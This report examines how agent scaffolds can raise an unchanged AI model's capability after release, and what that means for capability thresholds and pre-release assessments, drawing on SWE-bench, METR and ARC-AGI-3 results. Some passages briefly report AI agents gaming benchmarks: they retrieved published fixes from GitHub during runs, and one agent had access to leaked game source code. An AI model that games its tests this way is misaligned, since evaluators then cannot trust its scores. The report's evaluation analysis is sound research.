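# Agent scaffolds and capability thresholds: whether assessments of an AI model must allow for wrappers built later

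## What is a scaffold, and how can a released model become more capable?

A scaffold, sometimes called a wrapper or harness, is the software around an AI model that gives it prompts, tools and memory, and runs it in a loop so it can take a series of actions. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and don't normally change when people use the model. The scaffold is ordinary code, and anyone who can send text to the model can write a new one. A new scaffold can therefore make an AI system more capable after release, while the model's weights stay the same.

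This matters for regulation because some laws and company policies impose duties based on what a model can do. A developer runs a capability assessment, which tests for abilities that call for safeguards or restrictions, and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which the law or policy requires further measures. The tests have to run the model inside some scaffold. If somebody later writes a better scaffold, people may use a more capable system than the one the developer tested. Whether assessments should allow for this in advance, and by how much, is an open question.

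### From a bare model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, where the context is whatever the model receives in one call. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a single call can contain, counting both input and output. The model alone can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a program.

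Suppose a calendar program crashes every 29 February, and someone asks a model to repair it. *SWE-bench* (2023) tested models on tasks of this kind, drawn from real issue reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, with very little software around the models. The reports averaged 195 words, but the code they referred to averaged 438,000 lines, far more than a context window could usually hold. A keyword search therefore picked out files, and the model received the report and those files. In about 40% of cases, a search with room for 27,000 tokens found every file that the real repair had changed, and in the rest it missed at least one. In the calendar example, the model might receive six files, make a plausible change to one of them and stop. If the fault is in a seventh file, the change is useless, and nothing in the process would reveal that.

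An agent is a model running inside a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) reduces this to a formula, "Agent = Model + Harness". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
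2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a command.
3. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again.
4. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

In this loop, the first call on the calendar bug might produce a command that searches the code for date calculations, and the scaffold returns a list of files. Later calls open the most likely file and write a short script that reproduces the crash. The model then produces an edit, and the scaffold runs the program's tests, two of which fail. The scaffold adds the error messages to the next prompt, the model's next edit fixes the errors, and the tests pass. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence for a request to fix a login module. The weights are the same as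 in the single attempt, but here the model receives the results of each action as input.

A loop like this needs little code. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, found that the core of the mini-swe-agent scaffold had 100 lines and used a single tool, the bash command line. According to the package's PyPI page, each step adds to the message history, and each command runs independently of the last. The maintainers of SWE-bench use mini-swe-agent as a common scaffold for comparing models.

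Larger scaffolds add other parts. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls and fill its context window, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, a step called compaction. Compaction can lose something that later matters. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the full record outside the context window, where the scaffold can retrieve earlier events. Codex also has a planning tool that lets the model write and revise a list of steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists another part, a verifier that checks whether the task is complete without relying on the model's own report. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues add repeated attempts, in which the scaffold can generate ten repairs for the calendar and keep the best. The scaffold can also call other models, for instance one to propose a repair and another to criticise it.

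*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that the one purpose of all these parts is to give the model exactly the context it needs at each step. That description fits memory and tools better than it fits repeated attempts, since picking the best of ten repairs happens after the model has produced them.

### Capability as a function of three things

C(m, s, b) is the score that model m reaches on a fixed set of tasks, inside scaffold s, with inference budget b. The budget caps inference compute, the computation used while the model runs, which is often counted in tokens. A bare model is the limiting case, an agent that may call the model once and take no outside action. The notation is only a convenience, but *Harness Engineering* (2026) comes close to it. The paper hypothesizes, but does not measure, a curve on which success rises with the complexity of the scaffold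 and gradually flattens, for a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks.

How much a scaffold matters can depend on the agent's budget. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40, but it changed the share of tasks the same model solved by no more than 8 percentage points. On a tight budget, such a large difference in token use could determine whether an agent finishes a task. The best scaffold also depends on the model. Engineers at Anthropic wrote a feature to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending tasks early as its context window filled up, then found that the feature was useless for Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this problem.

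An assessment measures one point of this function. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol in which testers run a model with a set token budget for each task and a set number of runs. The score applies to that budget and the scaffold the testers chose. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities omits how the testers elicited them, it is really a claim about a test configuration. Testing a model in another scaffold helps, but it adds only one more point. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two models in two scaffolds each, which gives four points.

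A threshold is meant to concern the highest level of capability that a relevant actor can get from the model. In guidelines published with its protocol, METR (2024) says that testing should aim to score the capabilities likely to be accessible with plausible further work on the model. Who counts as relevant depends partly on the form of release. People can reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers, and the developer can change or withdraw access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo the release. In a report on later enhancements, METR (2024) points out that gains may come from the developer's continued work as well as from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

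The rise from the recorded score to that later best can be split into three parts. Let K₀ be the set of scaffolds that exist on the day of the assessment, and K₁ the larger set that exists at some later date. The testers use scaffold s₀ and budget b₀, while the actor later has budget b₁ available. Let best(K, b) be the highest score that any scaffold in K reaches on budget b.

- Scaffolds that existed but that the testers did not try add best(K₀, b₀) − C(m, s₀, b₀).
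- Scaffolds that people invent afterwards add best(K₁, b₀) − best(K₀, b₀).
- A larger budget adds best(K₁, b₁) − best(K₁, b₀).

The middle terms cancel, so the parts add up to the total rise, best(K₁, b₁) − C(m, s₀, b₀). No part can be negative, because the old scaffolds remain available and nobody has to use the full budget.

The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of tasks that one model completes, with weights that never change.

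| Scaffold | 1 million tokens per task | 10 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, used in the assessment | 42 | 44 |
| s₁, public at the time but not tried | 50 | 54 |
| s₂, written a year later | 57 | 66 |

The testers record a score of 42, below the threshold of 60, so the model passes as safe. A year later, an actor with ten times the budget reaches 66. Of the 24-point rise, 8 points come from the scaffold the testers overlooked, 7 from the new scaffold and 9 from the extra tokens.

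A more thorough search at the time would have found the 8 points but not the 7, because nobody had written the new scaffold yet. The 9 points are harder to classify. Testers with more money could have tried 10 million tokens, but with the best scaffold then available they would have gained only 4 points, because the other 5 require both the larger budget and the new scaffold. If the budget is counted first, it accounts for 4 points and the new scaffold for 12. Any study that divides a gain between better scaffolds and more computation therefore has to state what it held fixed.

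A safety margin is the distance kept between a measured score and a threshold, to allow for error and later gains. A margin of 10 points would have triggered safeguards at a recorded score of 50, so this model, which scored 42, would still have passed.

### Neighbouring terms, and the line at fine-tuning

The two scaffold parts of the split, which total 15 points in the example, can be called the scaffold overhang. This is the difference between the score recorded at assessment and the best score that better scaffolds later achieve with the same weights. Newer scaffolds often use more tokens too, so published figures tend to include some of the budget effect. The term "scaffold overhang" is less common in the literature than several others with overlapping meanings.

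Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more computation. Strictly, the elicitation gap is the difference between the recorded score and the best score reachable with methods already known at the time. It covers more methods than the scaffold overhang but excludes future inventions. *Frontier Lag* credits Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute with diagnosing the problem. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for anything that a third party with a better harness or more computation might bring out, and concludes that a provider's evaluation gives a lower bound on capability. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise treats the developer's own tests as a lower bound because scaffolding continues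 to improve.

"Capability overhang" has two meanings. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used the phrase to mean abilities that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew about at release (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* uses it to mean the gap between what models can do and what people ask of them, and reports that typical power users use about seven times as much "thinking capability" as typical users. Fortune (2026) covered the phrase in this second sense, which concerns how people use models and has little bearing on thresholds.

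In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the term "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model after its initial training. They sorted these into tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared enhancements by compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a prompting method raises a score as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5. The measure is specific to a benchmark and a family of models, so a gain of 5 in arithmetic does not imply the same gain on other tasks.

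Their category is wider than scaffolding because it includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so in the notation it replaces m with a different model, m′, while a scaffold changes only s. Introductory guides from BlueDot Impact and AISafety.info make the same distinction, and the AISafety.info guide describes a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. By that description, even the keyword search in the 2023 experiments was a rudimentary scaffold.

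A customer of a hosted model can build a new scaffold without asking anyone, but can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers the service. If the weights are open, anyone with the hardware and skill can do both. Scaffolding and training are harder to separate when a developer trains a model inside its own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can do this with Claude and its programming scaffold, Claude Code. A model trained this way may work better in that scaffold than in one an outsider builds.

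### What rules about models take for granted

A rule that attaches duties to a model before release works only if the developer can know the model's abilities by then. Goemans, Altman and colleagues examine this assumption in *Position*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They use "model-level governance" to mean measures based on a model's capability profile, such as tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that follow from them. They say these measures assume that the profile depends mainly on the computation and data used in training. That assumption weakens as more of the improvement in capability comes from what they call non-model gains, and they describe three main kinds.

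Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs, which raises b. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and elaborate prompting. The paper also includes fine-tuning for a narrow use, so systems gain covers more than changes in s. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. C(m, s, b) has no separate variable for assets. A scaffold can connect a model to a secret database, but only for the few actors who have one, so asset gain mostly affects which actors can reach a given point.

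The kinds often occur together. An agent that looks for security flaws needs tools to examine code and a large budget to test many possible attacks. The paper's main example of systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. The paper credits it as the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues write that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. They are concerned about the minority that do, partly because the method for building a scaffold spreads freely once people know it.

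The paper also addresses the objection that the model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The paper accepts that testing models remains necessary and argues for adding other forms of governance. It also suggests that testers ask what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is a narrower question than what the model can do at its limit. This specifies the resources and time available to the "relevant actor", but testers still have to guess which scaffolds will appear within that time.

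Rules based on training compute face a related difficulty, because compute becomes a poorer guide to capability, as BlueDot Impact observes, if users can later add to a model's abilities in ways that are hard to predict. Yet *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* points out that assessing the model is the only tool a provider has before release, and that the provider has no control over open weights afterwards. How reliable that assessment is depends on how much later scaffolds add. If they add two points to a score, a pre-release test is still a useful guide in all but the closest cases, but if they add twenty, a model that tested below the threshold could end up well above it.

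## How much have better scaffolds improved models after release?

Published gains from putting an unchanged model in a better scaffold range from a few percentage points to about 70. One experiment used tasks that the scaffold's builders had deliberately kept out of development, and the gain was 8 points, which was within the margin of error. The largest gains come from 25 public games that builders could study in advance.

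Few studies track one model for months while only its scaffold improves. Most of the evidence is pairs of scores, often from different teams working under different conditions. To judge later gains from such a pair, a reader needs to know whether the model's weights stayed the same, how long after release the higher score came, and whether the scaffold was designed for that benchmark.

### An early survey, and how to convert points into training compute

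In a survey published in December 2023, Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen post-training enhancements from earlier papers. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would.

The gain takes four steps to calculate:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and record its score, p.
2. Add the enhancement to the same model and record the new score, q.
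3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score q.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 requires a curve that relates training compute to scores. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds k points on some benchmark. The rise from p to q then equals k × log₁₀(C′/C), which rearranges to:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C = 10^((q − p)/k)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, an enhancement that adds 8 points has a gain of 10^(8/12), or about 4.6. The gain depends heavily on the slope of the curve. The same enhancement would have a gain of about 21.5 if tenfold compute added only 6 points, and about 2.2 if tenfold compute added 24.

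Davidson and colleagues often had too little data to draw such a curve, so they calculated a lower limit by finding a larger model, without the enhancement, that the enhanced model had beaten. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so they give Toolformer a gain of more than 20 on those tests. On question answering, the larger model it beat had used only about 7 times as much compute.

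A survey like this may overstate the gain, even when it reports lower limits. The method attributes every difference between the two models to the enhancement. If the larger model's developers used their training compute inefficiently, a smaller model might have nearly matched it without any tools. The scores also came from the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers tend to demonstrate a new technique where it works well. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but think the set as a whole is informative. Averaging the estimates would reduce random errors but not a bias that all the papers share.

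Gains can also be very narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. The survey also doesn't establish how much several enhancements add in combination.

Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. On that basis, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more organisations can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model.

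Only part of the survey concerns scaffolds, however. Any enhancement that involves fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model under the definitions used here. The survey covers three scaffolding techniques but had too little data to estimate the gain from two of them. The third was a type of agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of the model, keeps a memory and can learn from its mistakes. It had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but used about 80 times as much inference compute. "Chain of thought" prompting, which asks the model to work through a problem step by step, also leaves the weights unchanged. It had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, at ten times the running cost. The survey does not show how scores rose over time after each model's release.

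### METR's attempt to separate training from scaffolding

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured the effects of further training and better scaffolding separately. It built agents on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, fixing a broken one or answering questions using a browser. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

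METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same scaffold, a short prompt with tools for running Bash and Python commands. After its initial training, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6). METR puts the gain at 26 points before rounding. All of it came from OpenAI's further training, which changed the weights, so it does not count towards the scaffold overhang.

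METR then held the June 2023 model fixed and improved the scaffold in three stages:

- The first stage switched to OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools.
- The second added tools for editing files, browsing, handling images and structured reasoning.
- In the third, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model picked the best. METR had trained that second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

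The final scaffold completed 38% of the tasks (±6), 8 points more than the simplest one, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be roughly zero to 16 points. METR compared the 26-point gain from OpenAI's training to the effect of moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. On that scale, the 8-point gain from METR's scaffolding equals a little under a third of a model generation.

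The experiment is a good test of improvement after release in some respects. The model that took the actions kept the same weights throughout, and METR published about nine months after OpenAI released that version. METR also did no agent development on the 195 tasks, so it could not have fitted its scaffolds to them. The third stage is a weaker test because it used a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4 to choose among the actions, and someone without access to fine-tuning could not have built that.

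METR lists reasons why its figures might be too high or too low. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version of GPT-4, so they may have exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training. They also kept some types of task only if an agent had already had some success on them, which could inflate the differences between agents. The figures could be too low because staff left many obvious techniques untried, lacked full access to the weights, and used tasks that did not focus on dangerous abilities. Developers may have done less to train models for such abilities, which could leave more room for improvement.

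METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Two well-known open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. But METR tried only a small number of techniques, on models that are now old, and it expected substantial room for further gains.

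### Programming leaderboards

Leaderboards let many teams try to beat one another's results with the same dated version of a model. *UTBoost* (2025) reproduces the SWE-bench leaderboards as they stood on 15 December 2024. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that human reviewers checked. The table below compares an earlier and a later scaffold for three models. The corrected figures account for faulty repairs that the original tests wrongly passed.

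| Model version | Benchmark | Earlier scaffold | Later scaffold | Rise in points | Corrected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Lite | SWE-agent, 18.0% | CodeR, 28.3% | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Lite | Agentless, 27.3% | Agentless 1.5, 32.0% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Verified | Anthropic's own, 49.0% | OpenHands, 53.0% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The GPT-4 case covers the longest period. This version of GPT-4 solved 2.67% of the tasks with the setup from the original 2023 experiments, which used keyword search and gave the model one attempt and no tools. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) dates the SWE-agent result to 2 April 2024, five months after the model's release. CodeR, which divides the work among several agents, followed in June. In about seven months, the best of these scores rose from under 3% to 28% on the same weights. Most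 of that rise came from replacing a single attempt with a working agent, an improvement an assessor could make only once.

The second row may be the most informative about steady refinement, because one team improved its own scaffold while the model version stayed the same. The gain was about 5 points and came within seven months of GPT-4o's release.

All of these teams could see the tasks they were building for. CodeR's builders, for example, designed it to resolve issue reports, which is the task that SWE-bench tests. Teams also choose whether to submit a result, so a new scaffold that lowers the score may never be reported. The figures are therefore closer to the best result among competing teams than to what a typical developer would get.

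By July 2025, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, 71 organisations and individuals had submitted results to the two boards, and 58% were companies, many of them small. One entry, SIMA, came from a single developer who built on an open-source scaffold called Moatless. *UTBoost* lists Moatless at 24.7% and SIMA at 27.7%, both using the same version of GPT-4o, a difference of only nine tasks.

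### The 33% and 62.2% scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The most widely cited figures come from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes "low elicitation", a simple scaffold with little tuning, from "high elicitation", the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites this gap as roughly 30 points but notes that it covers one model and one benchmark.

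The 62.2% score was public before the 33% score, so the two figures don't show a model that started at 33% and later rose to 62.2%. The higher score comes from a 2024 announcement by the makers of Aide, a programming assistant. Pimpale and colleagues obtained the lower score themselves, in a February 2025 paper, using the version of the model that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024.

Anthropic had meanwhile reported 49% for the October version with a scaffold of its own. That scaffold was also simple, with one prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. If 49% is the starting point, the 29-point gap divides into two parts:

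- About 16 points separate Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold from one that the developer had already described. This belongs to the elicitation gap, since the better method was known.
- About 13 points separate Anthropic's scaffold from Aide. This is the part that resembles scaffold overhang.

Different limits on run length may explain some of the first part. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages. Anthropic let the model continue until it stopped on its own or ran out of context, and reported that many successful runs took hundreds of turns. Extra computation also contributed to the second part, because Aide's makers used more of it on each task.

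It is unclear exactly how long the 13-point gain took. Pimpale and colleagues identify the model used for the 62.2% result only as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name Anthropic gave to two versions, released in June and October 2024. The *Aide* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, doesn't specify the version either. If Aide used the October version, the gain took at most ten weeks. If it used the June version, the gain took up to about six months, and the comparison with Anthropic's 49% is between two versions with different weights.

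Although Aide was a general programming assistant, Pimpale and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring scaffolds often include knowledge of the test, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing test cases and trying again. They found a smaller gap between low and high elicitation on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and suggest this is because fewer people had worked on raising scores there. If they are right, a small gap on a dangerous capability may only mean that few people have tried to raise scores on it.

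When Anthropic published the 49% score, it wrote that it was confident developers would quickly find ways to beat it. Within eight weeks, the OpenHands scaffold had raised the score by 4 points.

### ARC-AGI-3: from 30% to 100% in a few weeks

The largest reported gains are from 2026, on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It puts an agent into a simple visual game without explaining the rules, controls or goal, which the agent has to work out by playing. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games on which the organisers run their own evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

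The score depends on how efficiently an agent plays as well as on which levels it completes, so an agent that scores 30% may be able to finish more than 30% of the games. For each completed level, the scoring formula divides the number of actions a first-time human player needed by the number the agent took, and squares the result. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score nothing. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores (1/2)², or 25%. If a new scaffold halved the agent's actions, its score would rise to 100%, although it could already complete every level.

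*Claude Opus 5* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July 2026, the highest score for any model at the time. ARC Prize had a short testing window and ran the model only at its "High" reasoning setting, not at the stronger "Max" setting. ARC Prize also has to use a scaffold, which it keeps simple and applies to models from every company, although people often call the result the score of the model alone.

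In August, less than six weeks after the 30.16% score, NVIDIA reported that the same model scored 100% inside AVO, a scaffold for long-running agents, completing all 183 levels of the public games. AVO keeps a memory of earlier results beyond a single context window, and a supervising component redirects the agent if it gets stuck. NVIDIA describes no further training of the model, so the gain appears to have come from the scaffold and settings.

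NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up low-level code for its processors, including in one run that lasted seven days. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, its engineers kept the same general agent and wrote a new interface, which gave the model each screen as a 64 × 64 grid of text. They took several ideas for that interface from VISTA, a scaffold that had already been used with Claude Opus 5 to complete the same 183 levels.

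NVIDIA warns against treating the difference between 30% and 100% as a measure of what AVO adds. The two runs used different reasoning settings and very different systems. They also used different games, since NVIDIA tested on the public set while ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private set. NVIDIA later edited its post to clarify this distinction.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (July 2026) removes one of these problems by comparing scores on the same 25 public games. In ARC Prize's run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% at the highest reasoning setting. The same model in NVIDIA's scaffold scored 85.1% and completed 170 levels, for less than $20 per game. An earlier version of the method used six role prompts totalling 1,821 lines, plus 4,690 lines of supporting code. The new version replaced them with a single agent and 50 lines of task-specific instructions, and relied on the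 framework's general features for the rest. The gain of about 72 points therefore required little code written for these games, though the scaffold's builders could still see the games while they worked.

That access makes the near-perfect scores hard to interpret. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Kepler, a scaffold in which the model writes its theory of each game as a program and checks it against what has happened so far. Kepler also scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. But that score came from final replays after its developer had worked on the same games, whereas the official rules test an agent on its first exposure. The developer disclosed that one perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent.

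Other builders took more care. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) gave each agent a single attempt, with no information from earlier runs, and used only one of the 25 games for most of the development. Even so, the paper acknowledges that only the private games can directly test whether the approach works elsewhere.

Scores on hidden games are much lower, but the reasons may have little to do with scaffolds. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53% on the competition's hidden set, compared with 1.21% and 0.87% for earlier prize winners. Competitors have to run everything offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, so they cannot call a hosted model such as Claude Opus 5. The gap between 16.53% and 100% reflects weaker models and less computation as well as unfamiliar games, and these figures don't show how much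 each contributes.

Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source scaffold, reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 and has released its code, so builders who want to reuse the public-set methods have a starting point. Some systems also improve their own scaffolds as they run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested VISTA, which builds up its memory during play, and a variant that lets the agent rewrite its own skills and tools. If an assessor approves a model in a scaffold of this kind, the approved system can later change without any new work by a person.

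The best evidence that a scaffold can make a large difference on games its builders have not seen comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested the model on the semi-private set in two scaffolds. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* cautions that two runs with the same reasoning setting may still use different amounts of compute.

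ARC Prize measured both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference between scaffolds is part of the elicitation gap, not a gain over time. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have missed those points on the day of release, before anyone had built a newer scaffold.

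## How much does the scaffold matter for recent models, and is the effect shrinking?

When researchers run the same recent model in several competent scaffolds, its score usually varies by less than 10 percentage points. A few pairings of model and scaffold produce gaps of 14 to 28 points, and a scaffold that does well with one model can do badly with another. The evidence doesn't show the effect shrinking steadily as models improve. But on programming tasks, updating an already good scaffold seems to add very little to a strong model's score.

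Most of these comparisons test all the scaffolds at about the same time, so they measure the elicitation gap rather than gains after release. But if very different scaffolds all produce nearly the same score, there is somewhat less reason to expect a later one to produce a much higher one.

### Separating the scaffold's effect from chance

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. A comparison between scaffolds therefore needs enough tasks and attempts to rule out luck.

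Vats and Golev used only 50 tasks, and each model attempted each task once per scaffold. Their 8-point difference came from MiniMax M2.5, which solved 38% of the tasks in a scaffold called Goose and 46% in OpenCode. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0 to 18 points. A separate table in their paper lists 17 solved tasks in Goose and 22 in OpenCode, which would make the difference 10 points. Vats and Golev also gave the three scaffolds nearly identical system prompts (the standing instructions that normally form part of a scaffold), so the scaffolds might differ more in ordinary use.

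Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure the role of chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Switching models changed 26%.

They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks, which gave twelve comparisons, each between two scaffolds on the same model. In eight of the twelve, the 90% interval excluded any difference above 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

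A single run can mislead even on the larger set. On the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. With both runs combined, no pair of scaffolds differed significantly. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on only 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. The 50-task study by Vats and Golev had similar limits, so it neither establishes nor rules out a moderate effect.

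Internet access can distort the results further. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access. Without such a block, a comparison may favor whichever scaffold makes the published fix easiest to find.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each developer's own scaffold with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 tasks. To avoid published answers, the study used private tasks from one company's code and contest problems that appeared after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was close to statistically significant, but the confidence interval for Opus still included effects as large as 7 to 10 points in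 either direction.

The average for Opus combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold did 9 points worse on the 61 tasks from the company's code and nearly 24 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for a new experiment to test. The 80 tasks also included all 24 on which the two developers' agents had disagreed in an earlier round of 256, so such tasks made up 30% of the pool instead of 9%.

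Leaderboard entries suggest that developers' own scaffolds have a small advantage. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% and 74.6%. The stated errors are 2.0 to 2.5 points, so the 2.7-point difference for Fable could easily be chance. On their larger set, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either alternative, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

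### Where the larger gaps come from

The 28-point gap comes from Starace, who tested three scaffolds on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The baseline was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second gave the model three roles: a planner, an actor that carries out the work and a rater that checks it. The third had the model write a full plan before executing it. Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each, and Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

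The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Level 1, all attempts | Level 1, faulty attempts excluded | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, faulty attempts excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
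| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A software defect caused the faulty attempts. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. This ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planning step. These attempts count as wrong answers in the "all attempts" columns, which penalises the two scaffolds for a fault unrelated to their design. Excluding them could make the same scaffolds look better than they are, if the fault occurred more often on hard questions. For Opus at Level 2, the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

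Other failures, such as prompts that exceeded a model's context window, brought the number of unfinished attempts to 348 out of 6,255. The unfinished attempts left 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level incomplete. All 15 involved Claude models, so the results for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are less affected by missing data.

The baseline also had different tools. It used an interactive web browser, while the other two scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor. Opus's Level 2 scores in those two differed by only 1 to 4 points, depending on how the analysis treats the faulty attempts, so nearly all of the 28-point gap is between the baseline and the other two. Tools are part of a scaffold, so this is still a scaffold effect, but a tester might have closed much of the gap just by replacing the browser.

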